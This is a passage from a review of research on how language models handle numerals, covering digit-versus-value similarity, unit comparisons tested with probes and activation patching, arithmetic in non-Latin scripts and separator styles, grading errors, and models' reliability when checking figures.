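| int(785) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| str(785) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The last column is the best guide to the influence of the digits, because numbers with similar digits also tend to be close in value, so part of what edit distance explains alone is due to value. Edit distance improves the fit under every prompt, even when the digits are labeled as a whole number, but value always explains more than the digits do, even when they are labeled as a string.

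Llama 3.1 reads 785 and 685 as single tokens, so tokenization does not explain the influence of the digits. The digit circles that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 would produce this kind of similarity, because they put 785 and 685 one step apart.

The researchers also had GPT-4o and the two Llama models rate the same numbers in base 4 and base 8. Changing the base alters the edit distances but not the quantities. In base 4, 785 is 30101, 791 is 30113 and 685 is 22231, so 791 is now closer to 785 by both measures. A model that turned every numeral into a quantity would give the same ratings in every base. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the share explained by value fell from 78% in base 10 to 34% in base 4, while the share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. For GPT-4o, the share explained by value fell from 43% to 30%, and the share explained by edit distance rose from 36% to 43%.

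The ratings evidently depend on the notation, but perhaps only because the models read base 4 badly. Base-4 numerals are rare in ordinary text, and those for 64 and above have at least four digits, so GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 have to split them into several tokens. Even a model with an abstract code for quantities would have to rely on the digits if it could not work out which quantity a numeral stood for.

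Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B just before it rated a pair of numbers. One probe predicted the logarithmic distance between the numbers, and the other predicted their edit distance. On 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithmic distance. The second probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.65 with the edit distance, and 0.53 with the logarithmic distance.

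The researchers take the overlap as a sign that the model entangles the two kinds of distance. Some overlap is unavoidable, since the two distances have a correlation of 0.27. The digit probe's readings follow value much more closely than that, so it seems to have picked up value because it could not isolate the digits well. The hidden state also comes from just before the model writes a rating that depends on both distances, so the probes may have read parts of that rating instead of the model's representation of the two numbers.

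### Is "similar" a question about value?

The question "How similar are these two numbers?" does not specify the kind of similarity. Someone could reasonably answer that 200 and 100 are similar because both are round, or that 785 and 685 are similar because both end in 85. Marjieh and colleagues chose the word "similar" because it is neutral about which properties matter. A digit-based rating is therefore not a mistake, and it does not show that the model would compare digits if asked which number was larger.

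Asking GPT-4o about closeness instead of similarity changed its ratings in much the same way as the int label did. The digits still had a slight influence on the ratings, especially for larger numbers.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of all pairs from 1525 to 2524, first as numbers and then as years. With numbers, logarithmic distance fitted the ratings better than edit distance in ten models, and neither distance could explain the ratings of the other two models, which were both very small. With years, the share that logarithmic distance explained fell from 71% to 48% in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 54% to 28% in Qwen2.5 72B. In half of the models, a measure based on each year's distance from 2025 now fitted best. The digits were identical in both tests, so the models evidently judge similarity partly by what they take the numbers to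 represent.

Digits have a stronger influence in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on phrases such as "2.5 meters". In the two models it examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". In most of the 24, similarity followed the characters more closely than the values. The best model put 75% of pairs of distances in the right order, and the average was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained to recover the true distances did hardly better than the ordinary similarity score, so the poor results were not just due to the choice of score. Embedding models learn to place similar texts together rather than answer questions, so these results may not apply to chatbots.

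### Choosing a test tube

Marjieh and colleagues removed most of the ambiguity by giving the numbers a practical meaning. In one question, the model needs a compound with a concentration of about 785 parts per million and must choose the test tube with the most similar concentration, either 685 or 791. They generated 6,474 such questions with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers. The wrong option always differed from the target only in its first digit, which was one lower. The right option kept the first digit and changed all the others.

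| Model | Wrong choices, three digits | Wrong choices, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Marjieh and colleagues interpret the wrong choices as a bias towards strings. But a model that compared strings would be wrong on nearly every question, while one that guessed would be wrong on half. Llama 3.1 8B's 47% on five-digit numbers is close to what guessing would produce. Some questions would also be hard for a model that compared rough magnitudes. For example, if the target is 899, the options can be 799 and 812, which are 100 and 87 away.

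A control that replaces the wrong option 685 with 891 would show how much the shared digits matter. The two numbers are similarly far from 785 (100 and 106), but 891 shares no digit with 785 in the same place. If Llama 3.1 8B chose 891 as often as it chooses 685, shared digits would not explain its errors.

The ratings are also a poor guide to the choices. Edit distance explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube and Llama 3.1 70B often did. A model can evidently be sensitive to the shared digits in 785 and 685 and still choose by value when the task calls for it. No published study seems to have repeated the test on newer models, but GPT-4o's results leave little room for improvement on numbers of this length.

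### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Units can also make the larger numeral belong to the smaller quantity, as when 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities with units was larger. They tested five models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families without instruction training, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and instruction-trained versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models. The questions used metric and imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units.

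They measure how clear a comparison is by its margin. With r₁ and r₂ for the two numerals and s₁ and s₂ for the sizes of their units, the margin is

M = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂.

The first quantity is larger if M is positive, and the second if M is negative. With base-10 logarithms and sizes in metres, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is

M = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 = 2.041 − 0.079 − 2 − 0 = −0.038.

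The second quantity is therefore slightly larger. A margin of 1 or −1 means that one quantity is ten times the other.

There are two natural ways to group the four terms. A model could convert each quantity to metres and then compare the results:

(2.041 − 2) − (0.079 − 0) = 0.041 − 0.079 = −0.038.

Or it could compare the numerals with each other and the units with each other, and then combine the two differences:

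(2.041 − 0.079) + (−2 − 0) = 1.962 − 2 = −0.038.

Both methods are correct if the model carries them out exactly, but the second can give wrong answers if the model represents each difference only roughly. Suppose it represents only that the first numeral is larger and the first unit smaller. This is true of 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the first length is shorter, and also of 130 cm and 1.2 m, where the first length is longer. The model would have to answer both comparisons the same way, so it would get one of them wrong.

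### Why errors on close comparisons do not settle the matter

All the models became less accurate as the margin approached zero. The smallest Qwen3 model was right nearly every time when one quantity was more than ten times the other, but only 75% to 79% of the time when the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller (a margin within 0.2 of zero).

A model that converts both quantities to metres a little inaccurately would probably make most of its errors when the quantities are close, because small conversion errors matter only then. People show the same distance effect when they compare plain numbers, and so do other language models. Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's errors with mixed notations are most common when the numbers are close. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 97% when one number was half the other to 68% when they differed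 by a fifteenth.

A model that compares numerals and units separately would also do worse on close quantities. If the units differ and M is near zero, the difference between the numerals must almost cancel the difference between the units, so the two differences favor different quantities. When one quantity is far larger, the two differences either agree or one clearly outweighs the other. The decline in accuracy is therefore compatible with both methods. To tell them apart, researchers must check which answers a model prefers among comparisons that are equally close.

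### What best predicts a model's preference?

Sasaki and colleagues measured a model's preference by how much more probable it found one answer than the other:

preference = average log P(tokens of the first answer) − average log P(tokens of the second answer).

They fitted linear formulas to the preferences on 20,000 questions and tested them on 5,000 others. One formula used only the true margin. Another used the two quantities converted to a common unit. A third used only two signs, one for which numeral is larger and one for which unit is larger. The table gives R² for the smallest Qwen3 model on close comparisons, with margins between −0.2 and 0.2.

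| Units | Two signs | Two converted quantities | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.763 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Imperial length | 0.710 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Metric mass | 0.723 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.635 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Metric and imperial length | −0.060 | −0.057 | −0.057 |

In the first four rows, the signs predict the model's preferences well, although they often don't determine the right answer. The true margin, which does determine it, barely predicts those preferences. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a "bag of heuristics" based on numerals and units explains the models better than conversion to a common scale. They take the phrase from Nikankin and colleagues' work on pattern-recognising neurons in arithmetic.

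The contrast between 0.763 and 0.022 exaggerates the difference between the explanations because the formulas are linear. A model that converted units perfectly might strongly prefer the larger quantity even when it was only 5% larger. Its preference would then jump as the margin crossed zero, and a linear formula fitted to the full range of margins can't follow that jump. The researchers therefore also fitted small neural networks, which can. On close metric lengths, R² rose to 0.356 for the true margin and 0.359 for the two converted quantities, compared with 0.736 for the numeral and unit differences. The gap is much smaller but still large, so the model's preference must depend on something other than the true difference between the lengths.

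The signs may succeed partly because the model answers some pairs correctly. The possible unit pairs include ones with the same unit, such as 110 cm and 120 cm, where the larger numeral is always correct. If the model answers these confidently, the signs will predict its preferences even though it has made no error. The scores would be more informative if they covered only pairs with different units.

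A model that converted quantities with a consistent error could also appear to rely on notation. If it treated a centimetre as slightly more than a hundredth of a metre, it would usually choose the length in centimetres as the longer one in close comparisons with metres. A model that gave more weight to numerals than to units would do the same. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not rule out other mechanisms, including exact computation.

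The signs cannot be the whole explanation. They are the same for 11 cm and 1.2 m as for 110 cm and 1.2 m, since the first numeral is larger and the first unit smaller in both pairs, but the model almost never makes a mistake on lengths as far apart as 11 cm and 1.2 m. It must therefore represent, at least roughly, how large each difference is. Sasaki and colleagues tested a formula with a rough measure of each difference, based on whether it exceeds certain thresholds. This formula did about as well as the one based on signs for close metric lengths, with an R² of 0.749, and slightly better for all metric lengths, with 0.836 against 0.817.

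Rough size may also explain why the signs fail when metric and imperial lengths are mixed. A yard is 0.91 metres, but a formula based only on which unit is larger treats a metre and a yard the same way as a kilometre and a millimetre. With thresholds, R² for mixed lengths rose from −0.060 to 0.303, still far below the scores for metric lengths alone.

These results concern how models combine a numeral with its unit. They are weaker evidence about whether a model represents 110 itself as a quantity or as digits, because it could find the larger of two numerals either by comparing magnitudes or by lining up the digits. Sasaki and colleagues tested cruder cues, such as the difference between the first digits and the difference in the number of digits. Together with the units, these cues gave an R² of at most 0.186 on close comparisons. The model therefore seems to identify the larger numeral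 by some better method than comparing lengths or first digits.

### Changing the differences inside the model

A formula can predict preferences without describing what causes them, so Sasaki and colleagues also intervened in the models' hidden states. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that copies only part of a hidden state. Training finds the part that behaves most like a chosen variable, such as the difference between the numerals.

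For example, the researcher runs the model on 110 cm and 1.2 m, but copies in the numeral part from a question about 300 m and 2 m, where the difference is log 300 − log 2 = 2.18. The researcher also copies in the unit part from another question that compares centimetres with metres, where the difference is −2. The new margin is 2.18 − 2 = 0.18, so the model should switch its answer from 1.2 m to 110 cm.

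In a test on metric lengths with the smallest Qwen3 model, the researchers tried four sets of variables on the same questions and averaged the results over three middle layers. Guessing would match the predicted answer half the time.

| Variables copied | Answers that matched the prediction |
|---|---|
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Two converted quantities | 80.8% |
| Numeral difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
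| Each numeral and each unit separately | 77.7% |

The numeral and unit differences also did best in the other models, including the 32-billion-parameter one, and in the other sets of units. When the researchers swapped the two parts or chose them at random, the results fell to about chance, so the success depends on finding the right parts.

However, the prediction in these experiments comes from adding the two differences exactly, which is the correct rule for comparing the quantities. The interventions are therefore evidence that the model compares numerals with numerals and units with units, but only the fitted formulas are evidence that it does so crudely.

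The choice of token may also have favoured the numeral and unit differences. The main tests copied the hidden state at the last token of the second unit, because interventions on those differences had worked best there. A model that converted the first quantity might do so earlier, at the first unit, and have begun the comparison by the time it reached the second unit. The converted quantities still scored 80.8%, well above chance, so the hidden states may contain approximate lengths on a common scale as well as the separate differences, as in the mixed design.

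### What happens when a model writes out the conversion?

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old, and all of them had to answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can first convert the lengths to the same unit and then compare the numerals, which is easier. Sasaki and colleagues give examples from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning version of the smallest model. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second. They did not measure its overall accuracy, and they point out that their methods would be hard to apply to it because the relevant information may be spread over many written tokens.

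Unit errors in arithmetic also suggest that notation affects a model's answers. Atta-Duncan gave Mistral Small 4, a 119-billion-parameter model from 2026, a problem that asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. The model multiplied 11 by 330 and answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. It was right on 69.9% of 1,000 problems whose units differed from the unit of the answer, and on 98.0% when the same problems used the answer's unit. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In these cases the model seems to calculate correctly with the numerals and then attach the wrong unit, as if it had handled the two separately.

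Mistral Small 4's answers had a median length of 11 tokens. Three versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 or 9 billion parameters, typically wrote between 168 and 205 tokens on the same problems and were right at least 99.7% of the time. This shows that a small model can handle units almost perfectly and that a much larger one can fail. It doesn't prove that writing more caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways.

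Written reasoning does not help if the model writes down the wrong rule. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 7B was asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. After finding the whole-number parts equal, the model stated that .11 is greater than .8 "since 11 is greater than 8", and chose 9.11. This rule is wrong for decimals but right for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied the same mistake in Llama 3.1 8B to test whether it depends on the form of the prompt.

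## How far does accuracy fall when only the notation changes?

In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, 580 + 20 is written ५८० + २०, with one symbol for each ordinary digit. A model that turned numerals into quantities before calculating would have to recognise ten less familiar symbols, but the calculation would be no harder. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *1,729 vs. १७२९* with 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems on numbers of one to eight digits. They wrote the problems in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts, and separately in six conventions for commas, points and spaces.

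### The same problems in twenty scripts

Reddy and colleagues tested four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five smaller ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To check whether the models could read the scripts, the researchers asked them to rewrite 30 numbers from each script in ordinary digits. Average accuracy was 0.92 for Claude, 0.89 for both GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.77 for Llama.

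The large models translated most scripts perfectly and failed badly on a few. Several misidentified Osmanya, a Somali script, as Osage, the script of a North American language. Llama always recognised Burmese digits as Burmese but never translated them correctly. Most of the small models could hardly translate any script, and the rest of the analysis excludes them.

The arithmetic test kept the instructions and words such as "plus" in English and changed only the digits. Average accuracy fell by 66% to 87%, depending on the model, and was lowest in Gemini.

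Reddy and colleagues told the models to "respond ONLY with the answer", in the script of the question, and counted only exact matches. They deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning and tools to measure the effect of the notation without such help. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception, since it normally does hidden reasoning before it answers, so its low scores may have a different cause from those of the other models.

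### Can a model read a numeral and still fail to add with it?

To separate the influences on accuracy, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + script + tokens per digit + operation + prompt + …,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. They excluded Gemini and five scripts because accuracy on them was too close to zero. The last column of the table converts their estimates into accuracies for a model that gets 80% of problems right in ordinary digits. The translation scores are averages for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, and the second column comes from four public collections of training text.

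| Script | Share of all digits in training text | Numbers translated correctly | Implied accuracy in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2% | 89% | 52% |
| Devanagari | 9.1% | 100% | 35% |
| Bengali | 1.4% | 100% | 31% |
| Malayalam | 0.4% | 100% | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.3% | 67% | 10% |
| Kannada | 0.2% | 100% | 35% |
| Tamil | 0.1% | 100% | 12% |

How well a model translates numbers in a script is evidently a poor predictor of how well it calculates in that script. All three models translated every Devanagari number in the test, yet using the script reduces the implied accuracy from 80% to 35%. They translated Tamil and Kannada equally well but did far worse at arithmetic in Tamil than in Kannada. Perso-Arabic has the best arithmetic score in the table, although Claude translated only 67% of its numbers.

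The low score for Chinese reflects more than a change of symbols, because Chinese numerals also have a different structure. In the test, 3,826,995 appeared as 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, which spells out hundreds, tens and ten-thousands much as number words do.

A model that can translate ५८० but cannot add with it is not automatically converting numerals into a common code. If it were, its skill with ordinary digits would carry over to every script it can read. Translation is easier than it looks because the model can convert one digit at a time, writing 5 for ५ before moving on to ८. To add without writing anything first, it must convert all the digits internally. These models can convert Devanagari digits, but they do not seem to do so reliably unless the task makes them write the result.

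There is one gap in this argument. The models had to translate from each script into ordinary digits, but never in the other direction, which the arithmetic test also required. If a model did use a common code, its chance of a correct answer would be roughly

P = r × c × w,

where r is the chance of reading both numbers correctly, c the chance of calculating correctly, and w the chance of writing the result correctly in the script. For Devanagari, r is close to 1. With c at 0.8, an accuracy of 0.35 requires w to be about 0.44, so the model would have to spoil more than half of its correct results while writing them down. That seems unlikely for symbols it reads perfectly. But a model that simply answered in ordinary digits would also lose the point, and the researchers' breakdown of errors covers separators, not scripts. Two more conditions would settle the matter: Devanagari questions with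 answers in ordinary digits, and ordinary questions with answers in Devanagari.

### Rare scripts, split digits and unhelpful prompts

Accuracy generally falls less for scripts that are common in training text, but the relationship is loose. Devanagari digits are about 45 times as common as Kannada digits, yet the implied accuracy is the same for both. Rare training data can explain why a model's arithmetic depends on notation, but that dependence is still evidence against an automatic common code. With such a code, a model would need enough examples to learn the ten symbols of each script, but it would not have to learn arithmetic again.

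Tokenization seems to explain less. A digit in a rare script may take several tokens, and accuracy was lower when it did. But one extra token per digit would lower an accuracy of 80% only to about 77%, and going from three digits per token to three tokens per digit would lower it only to 70%. The script penalties in the table are in addition to this effect. The two effects are hard to separate statistically because the number of tokens per digit depends largely on the script. However, the same tokens did not prevent the models from translating.

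The wording of the prompt also mattered. Naming the script made no noticeable difference, so the models' problem was not that they failed to recognise it. Starting from 35% in Devanagari, the estimates imply the following accuracies:

| Prompt | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the digits in Devanagari | 35% |
| "Plus" and similar words also in Hindi | 44% |
| The whole question in Hindi | 41% |
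| The whole question in Hindi, with a list matching each digit to its ordinary form | 49% |

Automatic conversion should not depend on whether the word between the numbers is English or Hindi. The Hindi word may help the model work with the Hindi numerals, or it may only cue the model to answer in the right script. The list of matching digits adds no new information for a model that already translates Devanagari perfectly, so it probably helps by putting the familiar digits in the prompt and indicating which symbols to use in the answer.

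Reddy and colleagues estimate that the best prompt recovers about 14 of the 45 percentage points lost in Devanagari, though they say that such prompts can "greatly narrow" the gap. None of the prompts asked the models to rewrite the problem in ordinary digits first, which is the obvious remedy, so we can learn little from the results about how well a model could do with the right instructions.

### Commas, points and spaces

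The second part of the study kept ordinary digits and changed only the decimal marker and the separators between groups of digits. The table shows the implied accuracies for a model that gets 95% of problems right when numbers are written in the American and British style.

| Example | Where people use it | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | North America, United Kingdom | 95% |
| 922 436.38 | Russia, Ukraine | 88% |
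| 922'436,38 | Switzerland, Liechtenstein | 84% |
| 9,22,436.38 | India, Bangladesh | 83% |
| 922 436,38 | France, Switzerland | 82% |
| 922.436,38 | Much of Europe, Latin America | 66% |

Separators lowered accuracy less than scripts did. When the researchers accepted answers in any style, all the large models except Gemini handled numbers with separators almost as well as plain ones. American-style commas even helped some models, as they had helped older GPT models.

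Accuracy is lowest for the last style in the table, perhaps because a numeral such as 4.359 means a little over four in English but over four thousand in German. In the sum 922.436,38 + 4.359, the model has to infer the convention from the first number. Reddy and colleagues also found that many of the groups of digits separated by points in training text are internet addresses rather than quantities.

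Part of the loss arises when the model writes its answer. Requiring the answer to follow the style of the question would reduce accuracy from 95% to about 90%. Telling the model which marker and separator to use brings it back to almost 95%, and two solved examples raise it to 99%. The hint therefore roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer compared with the same task without it. Reddy and colleagues call the hint's effect negligible, but they compare it with the condition that accepted any style. If writing the answer causes errors even with familiar digits, it may well do so with unfamiliar scripts too.

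Gemini did poorly with every style of separator. The researchers attribute this partly to its single-digit tokens, which none of the other large models use. That explanation is doubtful because Qwen3 4B also uses single-digit tokens, yet it was the best of the small models, with a peak accuracy comparable to that of the large ones. Single digits also worked better than groups of three in the models that Kreitner and colleagues trained.

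### Errors that come from the scoring

A program that marks answers can also misread numerals. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a popular set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages. GPT-5 had scored 97.6% in English but 80% in French. The marking program expected English separators, so it could not read 2.000 as two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting badly translated questions raised it by another 8.4. Gemma 3 27B had scored 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it answered in Bengali digits. With both corrections it scored 91.2%.

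The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test on Bengali land records, GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits for 97 of 107 documents where the reference answers used Bengali ones. Exact matching counted these as wrong whether or not the value was right. Reddy and colleagues also used exact matching, but they told the models which script to use.

Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan (2026), in *ArabicNumBench*, compared far more models, but their results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. They gave 71 models 210 short tasks that involved reading numbers but not calculating with them. Some numbers were in ordinary digits and some in Eastern Arabic ones, in which 580 is ٥٨٠. Some stood alone, while others appeared in addresses, dates, quantities or prices. The paper reports accuracies from 14.29% to 99.05%, although its tables also include a score of zero.

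Most of this variation comes from the prompt. Average accuracy was 28.76% without examples and 74.45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.57% without examples and 99.05% with three, but only 30.48% when the examples included written reasoning. Since it read 99% of the numerals correctly with three examples, it could presumably read them without any. Three quite different models each scored exactly 26.67% (56 of 210) without examples, which also suggests that the format of the answers determined many of the scores. The published averages combine the two kinds of digits, so they do not show how much harder the Arabic ones are.

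### Number words, fractions and scientific notation

Atta-Duncan made the most careful comparison of notations in English, keeping each word problem the same and rewriting its numbers. Writing the numbers from two to twelve as words made almost no difference. With scientific notation, Mistral Small 4 scored 99.6% and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 98.8%, after Atta-Duncan corrected for a problem in the marking program. The program had accepted answers such as 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4, so the models' original scores were 0.5% and 1.7%.

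Two compressed versions of Qwen3.5 9B lost 9.6 and 11.3 percentage points of accuracy with scientific notation. Most of the failures were answers that hit the length limit. Of the answers that finished, 98.6% and 99.6% were correct. The typical answer grew from about 190 tokens to 467 in one version and 520 in the other, so the new notation mainly made the models write more. They could have made more errors on a test that allowed only a bare answer, because they would have had no room for this extra work.

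Fractions had a clearer effect. Writing 1/2 instead of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points in four of the five systems, but not in GPT-OSS-20B. Calculating with fractions can also involve a different method, so the drop may not come from difficulty reading them.

There is little evidence on longer number words. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that embedding models did slightly better when numbers of up to four digits were written as words rather than digits, though they did badly with both. *Towards Spoken Mathematical Reasoning* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models have more trouble with mathematics spelled out in words than in symbols. However, its problems spell out whole formulas, so the difference cannot be attributed to the numerals.

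### Does written reasoning or code close the gap?

Nobody seems to have repeated the script experiment with written reasoning, with code, or with models from the second half of 2026, so we do not know how much of the 66% to 87% drop would remain. Several related results suggest it would shrink considerably.

After their corrections, Peter and colleagues found that accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between languages for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of these models also did badly in the script test. But according to Reddy and colleagues, the problems in this set use ordinary digits in every language, so they test reasoning in Bengali or Thai more than the reading of Bengali or Thai numerals.

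*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) also adapted the numerals, along with names, units and currencies, in 15 languages. Reasoning improved accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. Differences between languages appeared mostly in the later steps of a solution, whereas misread numerals would probably cause errors from the start. Language and numerals changed together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handling of the numerals.

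Extra reasoning may help models more with calculating than with reading numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on questions about whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, with either minimal or extensive reasoning. On long numbers, extensive reasoning raised accuracy by 28.7 percentage points on tasks such as arithmetic, but by only 9.3 on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting between notations. Ni concludes that reasoning gives the model working memory without changing how it represents its input. That may be right, but accuracy on the comparison and conversion tasks was already higher, so it had less room to improve. The gains also took 21 times as many tokens, and on shorter numbers extensive reasoning slightly lowered overall accuracy.

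Reasoning helps only if the model knows the rules of the notation and applies them correctly. In *NUMCoT* (2024), ChatGPT converted English number words into digits with 100% accuracy, but only 68% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which a model had to work out an unfamiliar number system from examples. The reasoning model o1-mini solved them reliably when a plus sign marked each implied addition, as in "twenty + three" for "twenty-three", but not when the signs were missing. Both studies used models that are now old, and the second had only ten puzzles.

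Code removes most calculation errors, but the model still has to supply the right number. Python's int function converts "५८०" to 580, although it rejects the Chinese numeral 三. Its float function converts "4.359" to 4.359 even if a German writer meant 4,359, so a program can calculate correctly with the wrong number.

### Why rewriting a numeral is not evidence of an abstract code

When models are free to write, they often put a number in familiar digits before converting it to another form. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to count items and report the total in a specified form. Asked for an ordinary integer, it complied in 159 of 160 replies. For three other forms, including English words with no digits allowed, it usually wrote the integer first and then converted it. It gave the requested form alone in 40, 19 and 12 of 160 replies.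 Open reasoning models similarly reason mostly in English, even when the question and the final answer are in another language, according to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026).

An example in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows each step of such a conversion. A model has to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the second digit from the right counts sevens instead of tens. It writes

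In base 7, 66 is 6 × 7 + 6 = 48 and 50 is 5 × 7 + 0 = 35. Their sum is 83, which equals 1 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 6, or 146 in base 7.

The model answers correctly and handles two notations for the same quantity. But every line of its work replaces one numeral with another according to a rule, and it does the addition in ordinary decimal digits. A system with no sense of how large 48 is could do the same. The model may also represent the quantities internally, but its written work does not depend on that and cannot be evidence of it.

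A model could do equally well in every script without having a common code for quantities, because a shared written form lets it reuse its practice with decimal digits. The same problem arises with bilingual people who translate a sum into their preferred language before solving it. A hidden-state swap of the kind proposed earlier, this time between ५८० and 580, would provide better evidence.

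## When can a model be trusted to check figures?

Auditors, hospitals and regulators may want language models to check accounts, drug doses, test results or the computing power used to train another model. Success in advanced mathematics may not make a model reliable at these tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a proof-checking language. But Ni describes models that judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, and GPT-4.1 got about 6% of Yuchi and colleagues' mixed-notation comparisons wrong.

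These facts are compatible because proving a theorem and checking figures require different kinds of reliability. A system that searches for a proof can fail thousands of times, because it needs only one valid proof and a proof checker rejects the failures. A model that checks 200 doses has to be right about every one, and often nothing else will catch its mistakes.

### How consistent are the best models?

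Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 136 groups of four easy questions. Each group had an original question and three variants, which changed details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Every model answered every question six times without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But they solved an average of 85.8% of the groups when a group counted as solved only if four answers to each of its four questions were all correct.

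If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this chance from 1 to 5/15, or a third. A group's score is the product of this chance over its four questions.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have solved about 70% of the groups by the strict measure, because 0.978¹⁶ is 0.70. It solved 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it failed almost every time. Four tries raised its score only to 97.9%.

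Misread images, rather than trouble with numbers, caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers had deliberately kept questions that at least one earlier model had failed. On tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and following rules, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% by the strict measure, but only 57.2% with low reasoning effort. A company that uses a low-effort setting to check thousands of figures may therefore get a much less reliable checker. People working with pen and paper also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

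### How many planted errors do models find?

Researchers measure how well a model checks documents by planting known errors in the text and counting how many the model reports. They also need to count false alarms, because a model that flags everything will find every error.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took the accounts of 43 large American companies and changed single figures by 0.5% to 20%. Fourteen models then judged 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with an error. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as wrong. GPT-4.1's arithmetic was usually right. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then objected that current assets were listed as $35.0 billion. The accounts it was given left out the other current assets. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by listing relationships to check. In an earlier study, *Automating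 Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rarely flagged correct statements.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100. The table shows how many of these errors Claude Opus 4.7 found in a single call and as an agent that could run code.

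| Instructions | Code available | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | No | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| One sentence | Yes | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Detailed | No | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Detailed | Yes | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Access to code helped only when the instructions told the model what to check. In the astrophysics test, the agent with one sentence of instructions never wrote a script, while the agent with detailed instructions wrote 21. Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, and the gain from code was statistically significant only in astrophysics.

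Other studies mostly found lower rates. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI papers, and 83.2% of the problems it reported in a separate sample were genuine. The review systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found fewer than half of the altered symbols and numbers in papers' mathematics. Two open models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found between 1% and 36% of numerical contradictions. Five models in *Performance of large language models in prescription review* found between 45% and 79% of 94 usage and dosage errors in prescriptions.

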